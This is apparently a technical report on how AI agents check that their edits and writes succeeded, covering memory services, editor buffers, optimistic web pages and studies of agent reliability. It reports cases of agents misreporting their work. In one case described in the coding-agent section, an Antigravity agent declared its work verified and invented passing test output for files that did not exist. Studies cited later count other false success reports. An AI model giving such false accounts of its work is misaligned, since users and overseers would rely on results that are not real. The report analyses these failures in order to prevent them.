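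The generation check also discards good answers. During default updates under load, it rejected 192 answers, and a later analysis found no conflict in any of them. The check detects only that an update overlapped the read, not whether the overlap did any harm. In one run that used the lock during a burst of full rebuilds, the service turned away 64 requests. The first rejection came about seven seconds before the first update, so the lock can't have been the only cause.

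After a failed update, both protections refuse every read until another update succeeds. Neither checks the content, so they can't distinguish a mixed store from one whose content is complete and new. Refusing reads prevents a conflicting answer after a failure at step 2. After a failure at step 3, it withholds a good answer but also prevents the false confirmation.

Refusing reads makes the store less available, and it can go on refusing them indefinitely if nobody repairs it. Qiu and Chen mention the alternative of returning what is there with a warning that the last update didn't finish. An agent that reads and understands the warning could still use the data to answer a customer's question, but not to confirm the update. Either protection would need more work before several processes could share one store, since every program that writes to it would have to take part.

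### Memories that Hindsight derives later

Hindsight, the other service in the study, finishes part of its work after it has reported success. Its storing operation, retain, extracts facts from the text, identifies the people and things they mention, and links them, according to *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025). Hindsight's *Retain* explains that after retain returns, a background process combines related facts into "observations". Until that process finishes, a read can return the new fact about Alice alongside an older observation.

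Qiu and Chen found a different kind of conflict in version 0.10.2. Hindsight retrieves an observation in one query and its supporting source text in a later one. If somebody edits the source between the two queries, the observation can name Seattle while the source text names another city. Both carried the same date because the edit hadn't changed it, so a reader couldn't tell which was newer. Qiu and Chen forced this conflict in ten controlled runs, and it did not occur in ten matching runs where all the queries used one database snapshot. Without forced timing, it occurred once in 2,551 ordinary reads.

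Hindsight has since changed some of this code. Its *Changelog* lists a fix in version 0.10.3 that applies each batch of observation changes all at once, and an option in version 1.1.0 to update a memory's date when editing it. Neither entry mentions reading an observation and its source together, so the conflict may remain.

When a new fact contradicts an observation, Hindsight keeps the history, so an old value in an observation doesn't always mean the update failed. Hindsight's *Observations* gives the example "Alice works at Meta (previously thought to work at Google)". An agent that searched for "Google" to check whether a correction had worked would get a false alarm. It can avoid this by asking only for the underlying facts and looking at the most recent one.

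A successful retain can also leave nothing for a read to find. If the model extracts no facts from a document, Hindsight stores the document and reports the operation as completed, but its searches cover only memories, so they won't find the document however long the agent waits. The agent can look up the document's `memory_unit_count` and, if it is zero, have Hindsight process the stored text again. Hindsight advises this because the same borderline document can produce facts on one attempt and none on the next.

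Mem0, another memory service, queues each new memory by default and returns the status "PENDING" with an event identifier, according to its *async mode default change*. An agent that searches immediately may find nothing. The developer can have Mem0 send a notification when it has processed the memory, or set `async_mode` to false so that the call returns the finished memory.

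## Coding agents, editor buffers and edits waiting for approval

When someone opens a file in a code editor, the editor copies the text from disk into a buffer in its own memory. Typing changes the buffer, and saving writes it back to disk, so the buffer and the file on disk can differ. Suppose the shop's settings file is open in an editor while the agent raises the delivery charge from €4 to €5. The new charge may be in the buffer, on the disk or in both. The buffer is private to the editor, unlike the operating system's page cache, which all programs on the computer share. Reading the file with a terminal command therefore tests whether the edit has left the editor.

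A coding agent usually has one tool for editing, another for reading and a terminal for running tests, and these may not all use the same copy of a file. Error markers in an editor often come from a language server, a separate program that analyses the code. According to GenLSP, a library for building language servers, once the editor has opened a file, the server must rely on the editor's version and not read the file itself. If an agent's fix is only in the editor's unsaved buffer, the markers can disappear while a build in the terminal still fails.

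### Reading through the editor or from the disk

The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to editors, has a method for reading files through the editor. The protocol's *File System* says that the result includes unsaved changes. This helps an agent that is about to edit a file, because it gets the text the user is working on, but it makes the method a poor way to check that an edit was saved. If an agent changes €4 to €5 and the editor puts the edit in the buffer without saving it, the method returns €5 while the file still has €4.

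Not every agent uses the method. In *ACP*, a user offered it to the command-line agent of Cursor, a code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code, and asked the agent to read a file. The agent read the file directly from disk without calling the method. Version 2 of the protocol, in preview since 20 November 2026, removes reading and writing through the editor. benbrandt, who wrote the proposal, explains that few editors and agents had adopted these methods and most agents kept using their own tools.

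Reading from the disk avoids this false confirmation, but the agent then misses whatever the user hasn't saved. Sharma's *Fix Files v2 agent reads ignoring unsaved editor buffers* describes a development tool whose agents received old text from the disk while the user had newer text in the editor. The agents could then write a patch that didn't fit the newer text.

### Proposed and applied edits

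Many coding tools show an agent's edits as highlighted diffs, with buttons such as Keep and Undo or Accept and Reject. The buttons look similar across tools but don't show whether the edit is already on disk.

| Product | When an edit reaches the disk |
|---|---|
| VS Code with Copilot | Before the user selects Keep |
| VS Code, files the user has marked as sensitive | After the user approves the edit |
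| K2view's Studio AI, Edit Mode | After the user accepts the edit |

In VS Code, tests that run before the user selects Keep use the new code, because the edit is already on disk. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that Keep only clears the "pending" mark and doesn't commit anything to Git. Undo removes the edit from disk, so an agent's correct report that the tests pass can become outdated. In the Edit Mode described in K2view's *Code Editing with @Coder (Legacy)*, tests run before approval would use the old code.

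Users often misunderstand when edits reach the real files. In *Feature request*, a user of OpenAI's Codex asks for reviews like Copilot's, believing that only accepted changes reach those files, but VS Code writes the changes before the user accepts them. VS Code's tutorial, *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, adds to the confusion by calling the edits "proposed changes".

Whether an editor saves an agent's edits before approval can also change between versions. In *Autosave file when editing agent*, from August 2025, a Cursor user reports that after an update, Cursor on macOS no longer saved an agent's edits until the user pressed Keep, while Cursor on Windows still saved them beforehand. Cursor's staff suggested adjusting the automatic save settings, but the user had always kept automatic saving off. A later staff reply, in *Review of changes done in Agent/Chat window disappears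 after Cursor restart*, describes edits that stayed on disk when the record of which ones awaited review disappeared. An agent therefore can't tell from a Keep button whether its tests will use the saved file or the editor's unsaved copy.

### An edit that stayed in the buffer

*Agent edits sometimes not saving file to disk* describes an agent that got stuck because its edit never left the editor. The user had Cursor 1.6.42, from September 2025, and the agent was fixing build errors after a large reorganisation of the code. It repeated these steps:

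1. It read the file and found that its change was missing.
2. It called the patch tool, which changed nothing.
3. It ran the build, which failed again.

A dot on the file's tab showed that the editor had unsaved changes. Most likely, the read tool and the build used the disk, while the patch tool used the editor's buffer, which already contained the change. If so, each tool gave a correct result for its own copy. The read-back correctly showed that the change hadn't reached the disk, but the agent repeated the edit when the file only needed saving. The user could end the loop by saving the file by hand.

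The user had been accepting and rejecting other changes while the agent worked, and suspected that a rejection had conflicted with a patch. Nobody from Cursor replied before the thread closed automatically, so the cause remains unconfirmed. In October 2025, a second user reported much the same problem in *Serious problem with agent's work*. The agent didn't see its own earlier edits until the user switched to each file and saved it.

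The same kind of fault can produce a false confirmation if the read tool reads the editor's copy. In *Constantly failing to persist changes to disk*, about a November 2025 version, a Cursor staff member noted that the agent's `read_file` tool showed the new text while the Windows commands `type` and `findstr` still showed the old, so an agent that checked only with `read_file` would have reported success.

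This agent noticed the problem, said its editing tool was broken and started changing files with PowerShell scripts instead. The user estimated that the fault occurred about half the time, but couldn't reproduce it on demand. The staff member thought a cache no longer matched the files on disk and asked for logs. The user later supplied some, but the thread closed without a diagnosis.

### An edit that the editor later overwrote

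A script writes the edit to disk, but the editor may still hold the old text. The following sequence adapts the steps in *Agent edits should sync with the open editor buffer*, a Cursor feature request from a product manager at Booking.com, to the shop's settings file.

| Step | Charge in the buffer | Charge on disk |
|---|---|---|
| The user types a comment in the file without saving | €4 | €4 |
| The agent changes the charge | €4 | €5 |
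| The agent reads the file in the terminal | €4 | €5 |
| The user saves the comment | €4 | €4 |

The agent's read-back and its report of a €5 charge were both correct. The edit was on disk at that moment, so a better read would not have changed the outcome. The last step may not need the user, since an editor that saves automatically after a delay can overwrite the edit.

VS Code guards against this by refusing to save a file that has changed on disk and offering a comparison of the two versions, according to LearnKu's *Preventing dirty writes in VSCode*, which reproduces VS Code's help text. The feature request doesn't explain why Cursor's version of this safeguard failed to stop the save. JetBrains' *File cache conflict* explains that the editor IntelliJ IDEA also asks the user to choose, either loading the version on disk or keeping the one in memory. A user who keeps the version in memory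 to save a comment would still bring back the old charge.

The product manager attributes five earlier threads to this one cause, which seems too simple. One of them is the report of the agent stuck in a loop, where the edit was in the buffer but not on the disk. According to the feature request, however, Cursor's edit tools write only to the disk. Different versions or tools may have behaved differently. The preferred fix in the request is to send the agent's edits through the open buffer. This would prevent the overwriting, but Cursor would also have to save the buffer after each edit, or the build would again run on old code. Cursor's staff called the conflict "a known pain point" and said they were working on it, but gave no date.

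Zed, another code editor, refuses the agent's edit if the file has unsaved changes. Sobo's *Re-add save_file and restore_file_from_disk agent tools* added tools that let the agent save or discard those changes once the user had agreed. The edit tool also checks whether the file has changed on disk since the agent last read it. Zed's checks resemble the version checks in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, but also cover unsaved text. In May 2026, Brandt changed the process in *agent* so that Zed itself asks the user to save or discard the changes. The separate tools no longer appear in Zed's tool list.

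Other parts of an editor can undo a confirmed edit. In *Agent code changes are automatically deleted*, a user saw an edit appear and vanish almost at once. Cursor's staff blamed a known bug that occurred when the same file was open in both the review tab and an ordinary tab, and suggested closing one of them. A staff reply in *Agent changes undone on tab close* said that closing a chat without accepting its edits could also revert them, and mentioned a recent fix.

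The same symptom can have a cause outside the editor's code. In *Agent changes in non-opened file revert on file open*, a user accepted an agent's edits and found them gone on opening the file. Staff first suspected the review tab, but the user hadn't used it. The cause was a file-transfer extension whose "download on open" option replaced the local file with an older one from a server. The user could easily have blamed the agent or the buffer and kept repeating the edit.

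An agent can reduce the risk by checking its files again at the end of the task and by committing its edits to Git soon after making them. A later save can overwrite the working file, but the commit still holds the agent's edits.

### Passing tests for files that nobody could find

A stale buffer can't fully explain the missing files that a user of Antigravity, Google's coding environment for agents, reported on 15 May 2026. According to *Antigravity bug* (2026), the agent presented changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then said the work was finished and verified, and its summary included output from a new script and three named tests, all passing. The user searched the computer for the new script and the new test file but found neither, and Git's history had no record of them.

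The report's evidence doesn't fully support its claim that none of the seven changes reached the disk. The report quotes the agent as saying that the user had confirmed an uncommitted change to one of the files, `types.ts`. Five of the seven files were in a submodule, a Git repository nested inside another. The printed `git status` output comes from the outer repository and shows only that the submodule contains modified and untracked content, so some of the edits could have reached the disk. The search for the two new files is stronger evidence, but the command discarded error messages, so a folder it couldn't open would have looked the same as one without the files.

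The files may be missing because the edits were only ever proposals. The editing tool may have reported success after only proposing the edits, the review screen may have displayed those proposals, and "Accept all" may have failed to write them. Antigravity's file tools had failed before. In *[Bug] File Edit Tool Hangs with +0 -0* (2026), a user reports that the edit tool hung without finishing its writes, while terminal commands wrote to the same files immediately.

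Edits stuck waiting for approval can't explain the test results, because a terminal that uses the real disk returns an error if the agent tells it to run a missing script. The tests could have passed only if the terminal used another copy of the project that contained the new files, and nothing in the report suggests that it did. The model more likely invented the output. The original record of the terminal commands and their results could show whether it did, but the report doesn't include that record. Its error trace comes from an earlier failure, in which the model exceeded its output limit.

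When the user pointed out the missing files and asked what had happened, the agent said that its edits had been held in a "virtualized buffer" until the user accepted them, and that it had hallucinated the test output. This explanation isn't evidence of how Antigravity works, because the model couldn't see the code behind its tools and wrote the explanation after the user had told it what was wrong. The report still bases much of its list of defects on this explanation, including the claim that Antigravity's shell commands return made-up output. The model could have written false results into its summary even if the shell was working correctly.

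Another thread on Google's forum, *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, casts doubt on the buffer explanation. The user ivan_terrible found that proposed code was already in the file before anyone accepted it, and would be included in a Git commit. This conflicts with one reply in the thread, according to which Accept puts the proposed change into the file. According to a second reply, Reject can return a file to its earlier state, which fits edits that are already on disk. Antigravity may have behaved differently in different versions, but the agent's confession isn't enough to establish whether its edits were on disk.

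The user also described two earlier false reports from the same five days. The agent had listed six items as written when three were empty outlines, and had called a service active when it was crashing and restarting. The first report suggests that the agent tends to overstate how much it has finished. The second is weaker evidence of this, because a program that keeps restarting is briefly active each time, and the agent could have checked at such a moment.

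### Checks that tell the cases apart

Four checks would give different results in the three reports.

| Check | Edit only in the buffer | Edit overwritten by a later save | Antigravity's new files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file in the terminal | Old text | New text before the save, old text after it | No such file |
| Compare hashes | No match | A match before the save, none after it | Nothing to hash |
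| Look at `git status` and `git diff` | Agent's edit missing | Agent's edit present before the save, missing after it | New files missing |
| Run the tests in a fresh copy | Old code | New code, if the agent committed before the save | Test file missing |

Reading the file through the terminal is the quickest check. If the terminal shows the old text and the editor shows the new text with an unsaved mark, the edit is in the buffer, and the agent should ask the user to save it. If neither shows the new text, saving won't help, and the agent should look at what its editing tool returned.

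A hash works like the checksum in the file transfer example. The agent can hash the text it meant to write and the file on disk, then compare the two hashes, which will reveal even a small difference in a long file. It has to compute the second hash in the terminal, because a hash of text supplied by the editor will match even if the disk still has the old version. The hashes can also differ after a successful save, since some editors reformat a file or change its line endings when they save it.

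`git status` lists the files that differ from the last commit, and `git diff` shows the changed lines. Zed's *Tools* suggests running the shorter `git diff --stat` before finishing a task. These commands read files from disk, so they miss unsaved changes in an editor buffer. But they do include changes that an editor's review list may omit. VS Code's list of pending edits, for example, leaves out changes made by terminal commands. In a project with submodules, the agent should run `git status` inside each one. If the agent commits the €5 charge and the user's save then restores €4, `git diff` will show the line changing from €5 back to €4.

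To test a fresh copy, the agent commits its work, clones the repository into an empty folder and runs the tests there. The clone contains only committed files, so the tests can't use an editor's buffer or a new file that the agent forgot to commit. This takes longer because the agent may have to reinstall the project's dependencies. Passing tests also don't show that the working folder is correct, since a later save may have brought back the old text there. The agent should still run `git status` in that folder.

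All four checks depend on the terminal output being real. A model that can invent a passing test result can also invent a matching hash or a clean `git status`. In the Antigravity case, the user discovered that the files were missing by running the commands personally. A developer can automate this by having a program outside the model run the final tests and attach the original output to the agent's report.

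## Web pages and apps that show a change before the server accepts it

An agent that operates a website through the screen can read back a change that exists only in its own browser. Many pages show the new value as soon as the user clicks, before the server has responded. Developers call this an *optimistic interface* because it is built on the assumption that the server will accept the change. If the server rejects it, the page restores the old value, but an agent that checked before then will have confirmed a change that was never saved.

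An optimistic page sends the change automatically and may not show that it is still waiting for the server's response, whereas an editor usually marks unsaved text.

### From the click to the server's answer

React, a widely used library for building web pages, provides a function for this purpose. According to React's *useOptimistic*, the page keeps a confirmed value and displays a temporary one in its place while a request is running. Suppose the shop's agent uses an admin page of this kind to raise the price of a lamp from €40 to €45:

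1. The agent clicks "Save". React draws €45 at once, although the confirmed value is still €40.
2. The page sends the request and keeps showing €45 for as long as it waits.
3. If the server accepts, the page sets the confirmed value to the price that the server returns. React drops the temporary value in the same redraw.
4. If the request fails, the confirmed value is still €40, so React draws €40 again.

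When the server accepts €45, the page doesn't visibly change in step 3, so the agent can't tell from a screenshot whether the confirmation has arrived.

The server may also store something other than what the agent sent. In React's example, a page sends "b" to the server to be saved, the server returns "c", and the page then shows "c". If the shop's server adjusts every price to end in 99 cents, the lamp's price will change from €45 to €44.99. An agent that read the page during step 2 would report the wrong price even though the write succeeded.

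If the server saves the change but its reply is lost, the page goes back to €40 while the database has €45, so step 4 can cause a false alarm.

On a page that shows a list, fresh data from the server can appear next to an unconfirmed entry. The recommended approach in React is to use a function that adds the pending entry to whatever list the page currently has. If a colleague adds a product while the agent's product is pending, React puts the agent's product into the updated list. The agent could easily see the colleague's entry and conclude that the whole list came from the server. The library that Freitas and colleagues built for social networks also showed unconfirmed posts alongside fresh data from the server.

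React's examples differ in how much they show the user. A to-do list marks a new entry "(Adding...)", and a shopping cart puts three dots after a changed item. A follow button changes its follower count at once without marking it as pending. In another example, the server refuses to delete an item. React restores the item automatically, and the example's code catches the error and displays "Cannot delete. Permission denied." Without that code, the item would reappear with no message.

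### Why designers do this, and who notices a reversal

Designers use optimistic interfaces so that users don't have to wait for the server. SitePoint's *React useOptimistic production patterns for instant UI updates* puts a typical trip to the server and back at 200 to 600 milliseconds, long enough for users to notice. An optimistic page can respond within one frame, about 16 milliseconds on a screen that redraws 60 times a second. Servers accept most requests, so users usually see the correct result a little early.

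React SaaS Course's *Instant UI with useOptimistic* teaches that a page should never show a payment before the server accepts it, because the user must see the real confirmation. That is good advice, but an agent can't tell whether a particular page's developer has followed it.

A person who changes the lamp's price often stays on the page for a few seconds. If the price jumps back in that time, the movement catches the eye, and an error message may appear too. People who close the tab immediately can miss the reversal, but someone who works with the same price list every day has a fair chance of spotting the old price later.

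An agent usually gets screenshots, typically one after each action. It sees a page with one price or the other, but not the jump between them. If changing the price was the last step of its task, it may never look at the page again.

### Two seconds on the price page

Suppose the agent's account isn't allowed to change prices, and the server takes two seconds to refuse.

| Time after the click | Price on the page | Price on the server | Agent |
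|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | €40 | €40 | Clicks "Save" |
| 16 ms | €45 | €40 | |
| 500 ms | €45 | €40 | Takes a screenshot |
| 1,900 ms | €45 | €40 | Reports that the lamp now costs €45 |
| 2,000 ms | €45 | €40 (refuses the change) | |
| 2,050 ms | €40 | €40 | Has already finished |

A model that took ten seconds to write its report would make the same mistake, because it would still be relying on the screenshot taken at 500 milliseconds even though the page had changed back while it was writing.

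The screenshot catches any click that missed the button and some of the changes the server refuses. Suppose the server refuses 2% of changes, and half of the refusals reach the page before the screenshot. Out of 1,000 changes, the server refuses 20, and the agent sees the old price in 10 of those cases and the new price in the other 10. It therefore sees the new price 990 times, and in 10 of those it wrongly concludes that the server accepted the change. The check has reduced its error rate from 2% to about 1%.

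A screenshot at 3,000 milliseconds would have shown €40. But the agent doesn't know how long the server will take, and on a bad connection the wait could be much longer. If the page removes its error message after a few seconds, an agent that looks after ten seconds may find the old price with no explanation, assume that its click missed, and try again. A second screenshot is most useful if the first was early enough to catch a message.

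### Apps that keep working offline

Some apps store changes on the user's device and send them to the server when they can. Reloading one of these apps may not clear a change the server hasn't accepted, although a reload does clear a temporary value from an ordinary React page.

One example is Firestore, a Google database for web and mobile apps. Comments in its client code, as published on esm.sh, explain what happens when an app adds a document. The client library immediately puts the document in a local cache, and later reads include it "as if it had been successfully created" on the server. Firestore calls this latency compensation. The call that adds the document returns a promise, a JavaScript object that stands for a result still to come. The promise succeeds only when the server has created the document, and fails if the server reports an error. If the device is offline, the promise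 may stay pending for a long time.

A developer can therefore display "Saved" at two different moments, and the agent sees the same word either way. The word is good evidence that the server has the document if the app waits for the promise before displaying it, but no evidence if the app displays it as soon as the document appears in the local data.

Firestore also attaches two flags, defined in Firebase's *SnapshotMetadata*, to the data it gives an app. `hasPendingWrites` is true if the data includes local changes that the server hasn't committed yet. The other flag is true if the data came from the cache and might not be up to date. The flags can occur in any combination.

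| Pending writes | From the cache | What the agent's new price proves |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Only that the device has it |
| Yes | No | The same, even though the rest of the data came from the server |
| No | Yes | The server probably accepted it earlier, but the price may have changed since |
| No | No | The server has it |

The agent has to check the price as well as the flags. If the server refuses the change and the library removes it, no writes are pending either, but the data shows €40. The flags exist only in the app's code, so an agent that works from the screen can use them only if the developer has made them visible, for example with a "Saving..." label. To update that label promptly, the app has to ask Firestore to notify it even when only the flags change.

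Suppose the price list is an app of this kind, with a cache that survives a restart, and the connection is down. The agent changes the price to €45, sees the new price and reloads the page. The page reads the same local store and shows €45 again. Restarting the browser wouldn't help either, because unsent changes can outlast a session. Deno's *waitForPendingWrites* documents a Firestore function that waits for unsent writes, including those from an earlier session.

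For a person, this is mostly a benefit, because the app sends the change when the laptop reconnects and nobody has to type it again. But an agent's browser may run on a temporary virtual machine that its operator deletes after the task. If the app hasn't sent the change by then, the change is lost, even though the agent read it back correctly after a reload.

A developer who controls the app can have it call `waitForPendingWrites` before the machine shuts down. The function waits until the server has acknowledged every write the current user made before the call. It needs a time limit because it could wait indefinitely while the device is offline. It also returns immediately if no writes are pending, including when the server has already refused the change, so the app should then read the price from the server.

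### Mail that hasn't left yet

A mail program with an undo feature can show a message as sent before sending it. Suppose the shop's mail program holds each message for ten seconds after the user clicks "Send". The agent emails an invoice at 12:00:00 and sees "Message sent" at 12:00:02. It reports that the customer has the invoice, but the program doesn't start delivering it until 12:00:10.

The page shows "Message sent" whether the message is waiting on the mail provider's server or in the page itself. The agent's tool can safely close the browser at 12:00:05 if the message is on the server, but if it is still in the page, closing the browser could leave the invoice as a draft or lose it.

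This false confirmation can occur without any fault on the server, so there may be no reversal to notice. But the delay is usually a known setting, and the agent can keep the page open until it has passed. During the ten seconds, the agent can also reread the message and undo it if the amount is wrong.

Checking the customer's side too early causes the opposite error. If the agent can read a shared mailbox that should receive the invoice and looks at 12:00:05, it will find nothing. If it then sends the invoice again, it creates a duplicate, as in Li's experiments with late writes.

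Even after the undo period, the customer's mail server can still refuse the message, and the refusal notice may arrive minutes later. The agent should report the invoice as sent, not delivered, and, if the task matters enough, check for a refusal notice before closing the task.

### What studies of screen-reading agents found

Several studies from 2026 found that agents that judge their work from the screen often report success when the result is wrong. None of the studies isolates optimistic interfaces, so they can't show how many failures this design causes.

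Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, studied 40 open-source applications in which a language model operates a live screen. They confirmed 99 faults from issue reports and then looked for the same mistakes in the other applications, which brought the total to 335. In 119 of these, the application did the wrong thing without stopping or raising an error. The study counts faults in software, so it doesn't show what share of an agent's runs go wrong.

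Of the 40 applications, 58% observed the screen only through screenshots and 15% only through a structured description, such as the browser's tree of page elements. The rest used both. A structured description avoids misread digits, but it wouldn't show that a value is optimistic, because React puts the €45 into the page elements themselves.

Eight of the applications had tools that gave feedback too early. In cua, for example, the tool that presses keys returned success before the operating system had finished redrawing the screen, so the model received a success response along with a screenshot that still showed the old state. On an optimistic page, the screenshot instead shows the change before the server has accepted it.

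Shao and colleagues recommend that tools check whether the screen is stable before they report success. That would fix the problem in cua, but the lamp page would pass the check at any point between 16 and 2,050 milliseconds, because the price doesn't change during that time. Their fault-finding program also flagged Skyvern, a web agent whose code marked an action as completed without rechecking the page. The program's suggested fix, a check of the visible page, would catch a click that did nothing but would still accept the €45.

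Screenshots would be useful in some of their other cases. One agent typed a greeting in WhatsApp, but its click on the send button landed on its own small status window, which was on top of the desktop, so the message was never sent. A screenshot of the conversation would presumably have shown no new message.

#### Reports of success that were wrong

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ParaGUI, a system in which a planning model divides tasks among up to five agents, each with its own desktop. ParaGUI failed 125 of 233 tasks. It reported success in 111 of those failures and gave up or ran out of steps in the other 14. If it also reported success on all 108 tasks it completed, about half of its success reports were wrong.

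The researchers assigned each of the 111 cases a main cause. In 59, one of the agents made a mistake on the screen, such as misreading a value or clicking the wrong thing. In 33, the planner had divided the work badly or combined the results wrongly. In the other 19, success was claimed too early. Cases where a page showed a change before the server accepted it would most likely fall in this last group. The planner received written summaries but no screenshots, so it had little chance of catching an agent's mistake.

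The study's grading also relied partly on the page. For most tasks, a program inspected saved files or the browser's bookmarks. For shopping carts and checkouts, it read the live page's accessibility tree, which describes the screen to assistive software. If a shop had shown an item in the cart before its server accepted the change, the grader could have made the same mistake as the agent.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that use the screen with agents that use commands on 440 desktop tasks. The best screen-using agent completed 59.1% of them. In some of its failed runs, the agent took plausible steps and declared success without checking that it had saved its changes or exported the required file. The researchers call this a "self-checking and verification gap". They don't report how common it was, because they counted each such run under the navigation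 or workflow error that accompanied it.

They also rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to spell out the menus, confirmations and saving steps. The success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task. In the example they print, the new instructions include saving the project but not checking the saved file, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking would have helped.

#### Failed runs that changed something

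An agent that admits failure may still have changed the data. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LegacyWorld* with 28 tasks in Windows programs, including dental and clinical record systems. They started each run on a fresh virtual machine and used programs to compare the final state with the one the task required. For patient records in the dental system, they compared copies of the database from before and after the run. The table shows the results as percentages of runs in which the agents had instructions written by experts.

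| Model | Correct, reported success | Failed, left no unwanted change | Wrong, reported success | Failed, left an unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 96.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1 | 85.7 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 7.1 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 7.1 |

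The researchers repeated the test with instructions that a model had generated from screen recordings. In 8 of the 336 runs across both sets, the agent failed and left unwanted changes, and in 38 it reported success with a wrong result. Some of those 38 runs only returned a wrong value and damaged no data. Each agent tried each task once per set of instructions, so the differences between models are rough estimates.

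In one run, the agent added a new patient, reported success and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A check found the error by comparing the stored record with the number in the task. If the agent had checked only that a new patient appeared on the screen, it would have missed the error.

To measure the effect of optimistic interfaces, researchers would need to run the same tasks on two versions of a page, one that shows changes early and one that waits for the server. The server would have to refuse a known share of requests. The difference in false reports of success would then be due to the early display.

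### Looking more closely at the screen

Many agents have a separate step in which a model compares the screen before and after an action. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined 223 failed runs of one such agent and traced 61 to wrong judgments in this step. The model misidentified what changed on the screen in 43 of those runs, and in the other 18 it found the right changes but drew the wrong conclusion.

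The method splits the check in two. Ordinary software compares the pixels and draws boxes around the changed areas, and the model describes each area before it is given the agent's goal. The model then judges whether the action worked. This raised the share of completed tasks by an average of about 6 percentage points on one test suite and 5 on another, and made each task roughly 15% slower.

On the lamp's page, the improved check would find that €40 had become €45 and would probably rate the action a success. The check could still help if the page showed a small "Saving..." label, which a model looking at the whole screen might overlook.

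Such a label can also be lost when a screenshot is shrunk before the model sees it. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (May 2026), written for the Claude 4.6 models and Opus 4.7, advises developers to shrink screenshots because oversized ones make clicks less accurate. The suggested starting size is 1280 by 720 pixels, or 1080p for Opus 4.7. At 1280 by 720, a 16-pixel checkbox from a 4K screen is only about 5 pixels wide, and small grey text would shrink by the same proportion. For crowded screens, Anthropic recommends turning on a zoom function that lets the model inspect one area at higher resolution. An agent could zoom in on the area where a "Saving..." label would appear.

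Anthropic suggests a prompt that has the model confirm each step from a screenshot. This wouldn't prevent the mistake on the price page, because the agent would confirm the €45 at 500 milliseconds. The screenshots in OpenAI's and Google's loops would give the agent the same evidence.

#### A verdict for work in progress

If a checking step can report only "succeeded" or "failed", neither verdict fits while a request is still running. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) allows four verdicts. It records how an agent completed a task so that it can repeat the same steps later. After each step, a model compares two screenshots and chooses one of the four.

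| Verdict | When the model should choose it |
|---|---|
| Succeeded | The expected result is visible, or other evidence proves it |
| Progressed | The screen has moved towards the goal, for example because a save window has opened |
| Pending | The operation seems to be settling, and nothing is clearly blocking it |
| Blocked | Nothing changed, an error appeared, or the wrong window is in the way |

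The "pending" verdict would suit the lamp's page between the click and the server's answer. But under these instructions the model would probably choose "succeeded", because the new price is already visible. It would have reason to choose "pending" only if the page showed it was still saving. The instructions do forbid accepting a text edit while the editor shows an "unsaved" mark. Zhao and colleagues report no test of the "pending" verdict, and their final check of the whole task allows only yes or no.

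A stricter rule for changes that go to a server would mark each change "pending" at first, then "succeeded" only when something other than the page confirms it. EchoPath already accepts such evidence for downloads, where it can look for the finished file. It also stores a run for reuse only after a separate program, rather than its own screen checks, confirms the result.

### What each check can rule out

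The checks available to a screen-using agent differ in how much they share with the page that made the change.

| Check | What it rules out if it shows the new price | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later screenshot of the same page | A refusal that has already reached the page | A refusal still to come, or a change waiting on the device |
| "Saved" indicator | A pending or refused request, if the indicator waits for the server | Either of these, if it doesn't wait |
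| Reload | A value held only in the page's memory | A value in the device's local store |
| Second browser profile | A value held only in the first profile | A problem behind the server's answer, such as a cache that hasn't passed the change to the database |
| Query to the server | A value held only in a browser | The same problem |

Reloading too soon can cause a false alarm. If the agent reloads the price page at 500 milliseconds, when the server is just about to accept the change, the page will still show €40 and the agent may enter the price again. Reloading may also interrupt the request before the page has finished sending it. It's better to reload after any "Saving..." label has gone, or after several seconds if there isn't one.

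A second browser profile has its own storage, so it can't read the first one's pending changes. It is the strongest check in the table for an agent that has only a screen, though the agent has to log in again. The profile must be new, because a copy of the first would include the local store. To check a price, the agent can skip the login and open the shop's public page as a customer would. If that page still shows €40, the cause may be a cache in front of the website rather than a refusal, so the agent should look at the admin page in the second profile before it repeats the change.

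The developer can bypass the browser by giving the agent a read-only tool that fetches the lamp's record from the shop's system, even if the agent has to make the change through the screen. For old programs without such an interface, querying the database directly can serve the same purpose, as it did in LegacyWorld. The tool should return the stored price, because checking only that a record exists would have missed both a refused change and the wrong insurance number.

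Some browser tools can also record the traffic between the page and the server, so the agent can wait for the response to its own request and read it directly. In the example, the refusal would appear in that record at about 2,000 milliseconds, whether or not the page displayed a message.

If the agent has none of these and can't open a second profile, it can keep the page open, wait, reload and look again. It should then report that it submitted the new price and saw it after a reload, so that the reader knows which check it made.

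## What the cases share, and how to choose a read that can fail

A read-back tests a claim only to the extent that its result would differ if the claim were false. If the shop's agent would see the new address whether or not the database had stored it, seeing it is no evidence that the database stored it. Likewise, if a read often misses writes that succeeded, a missing value is weak evidence that the write failed.

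The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of a result if the write succeeded, divided by its probability if the write failed. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds of success before the read by this ratio gives the odds after it.

### Three reads, each with a 2% failure rate

Suppose 2% of writes fail, so the odds of success are 49 to 1 before any check. The figures in this example are invented.

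- A same-path read goes through the cache that took the write. It shows the new value after every success and after 95% of failures. Seeing the value has a ratio of 1/0.95, or 1.05, which lowers the chance of failure from 2% to only 1.9%.
- An independent read avoids the component that could hide the failure. It shows the value after 98% of successes and 5% of failures. Seeing the value has a ratio of 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, and the chance of failure falls to about 0.1%.
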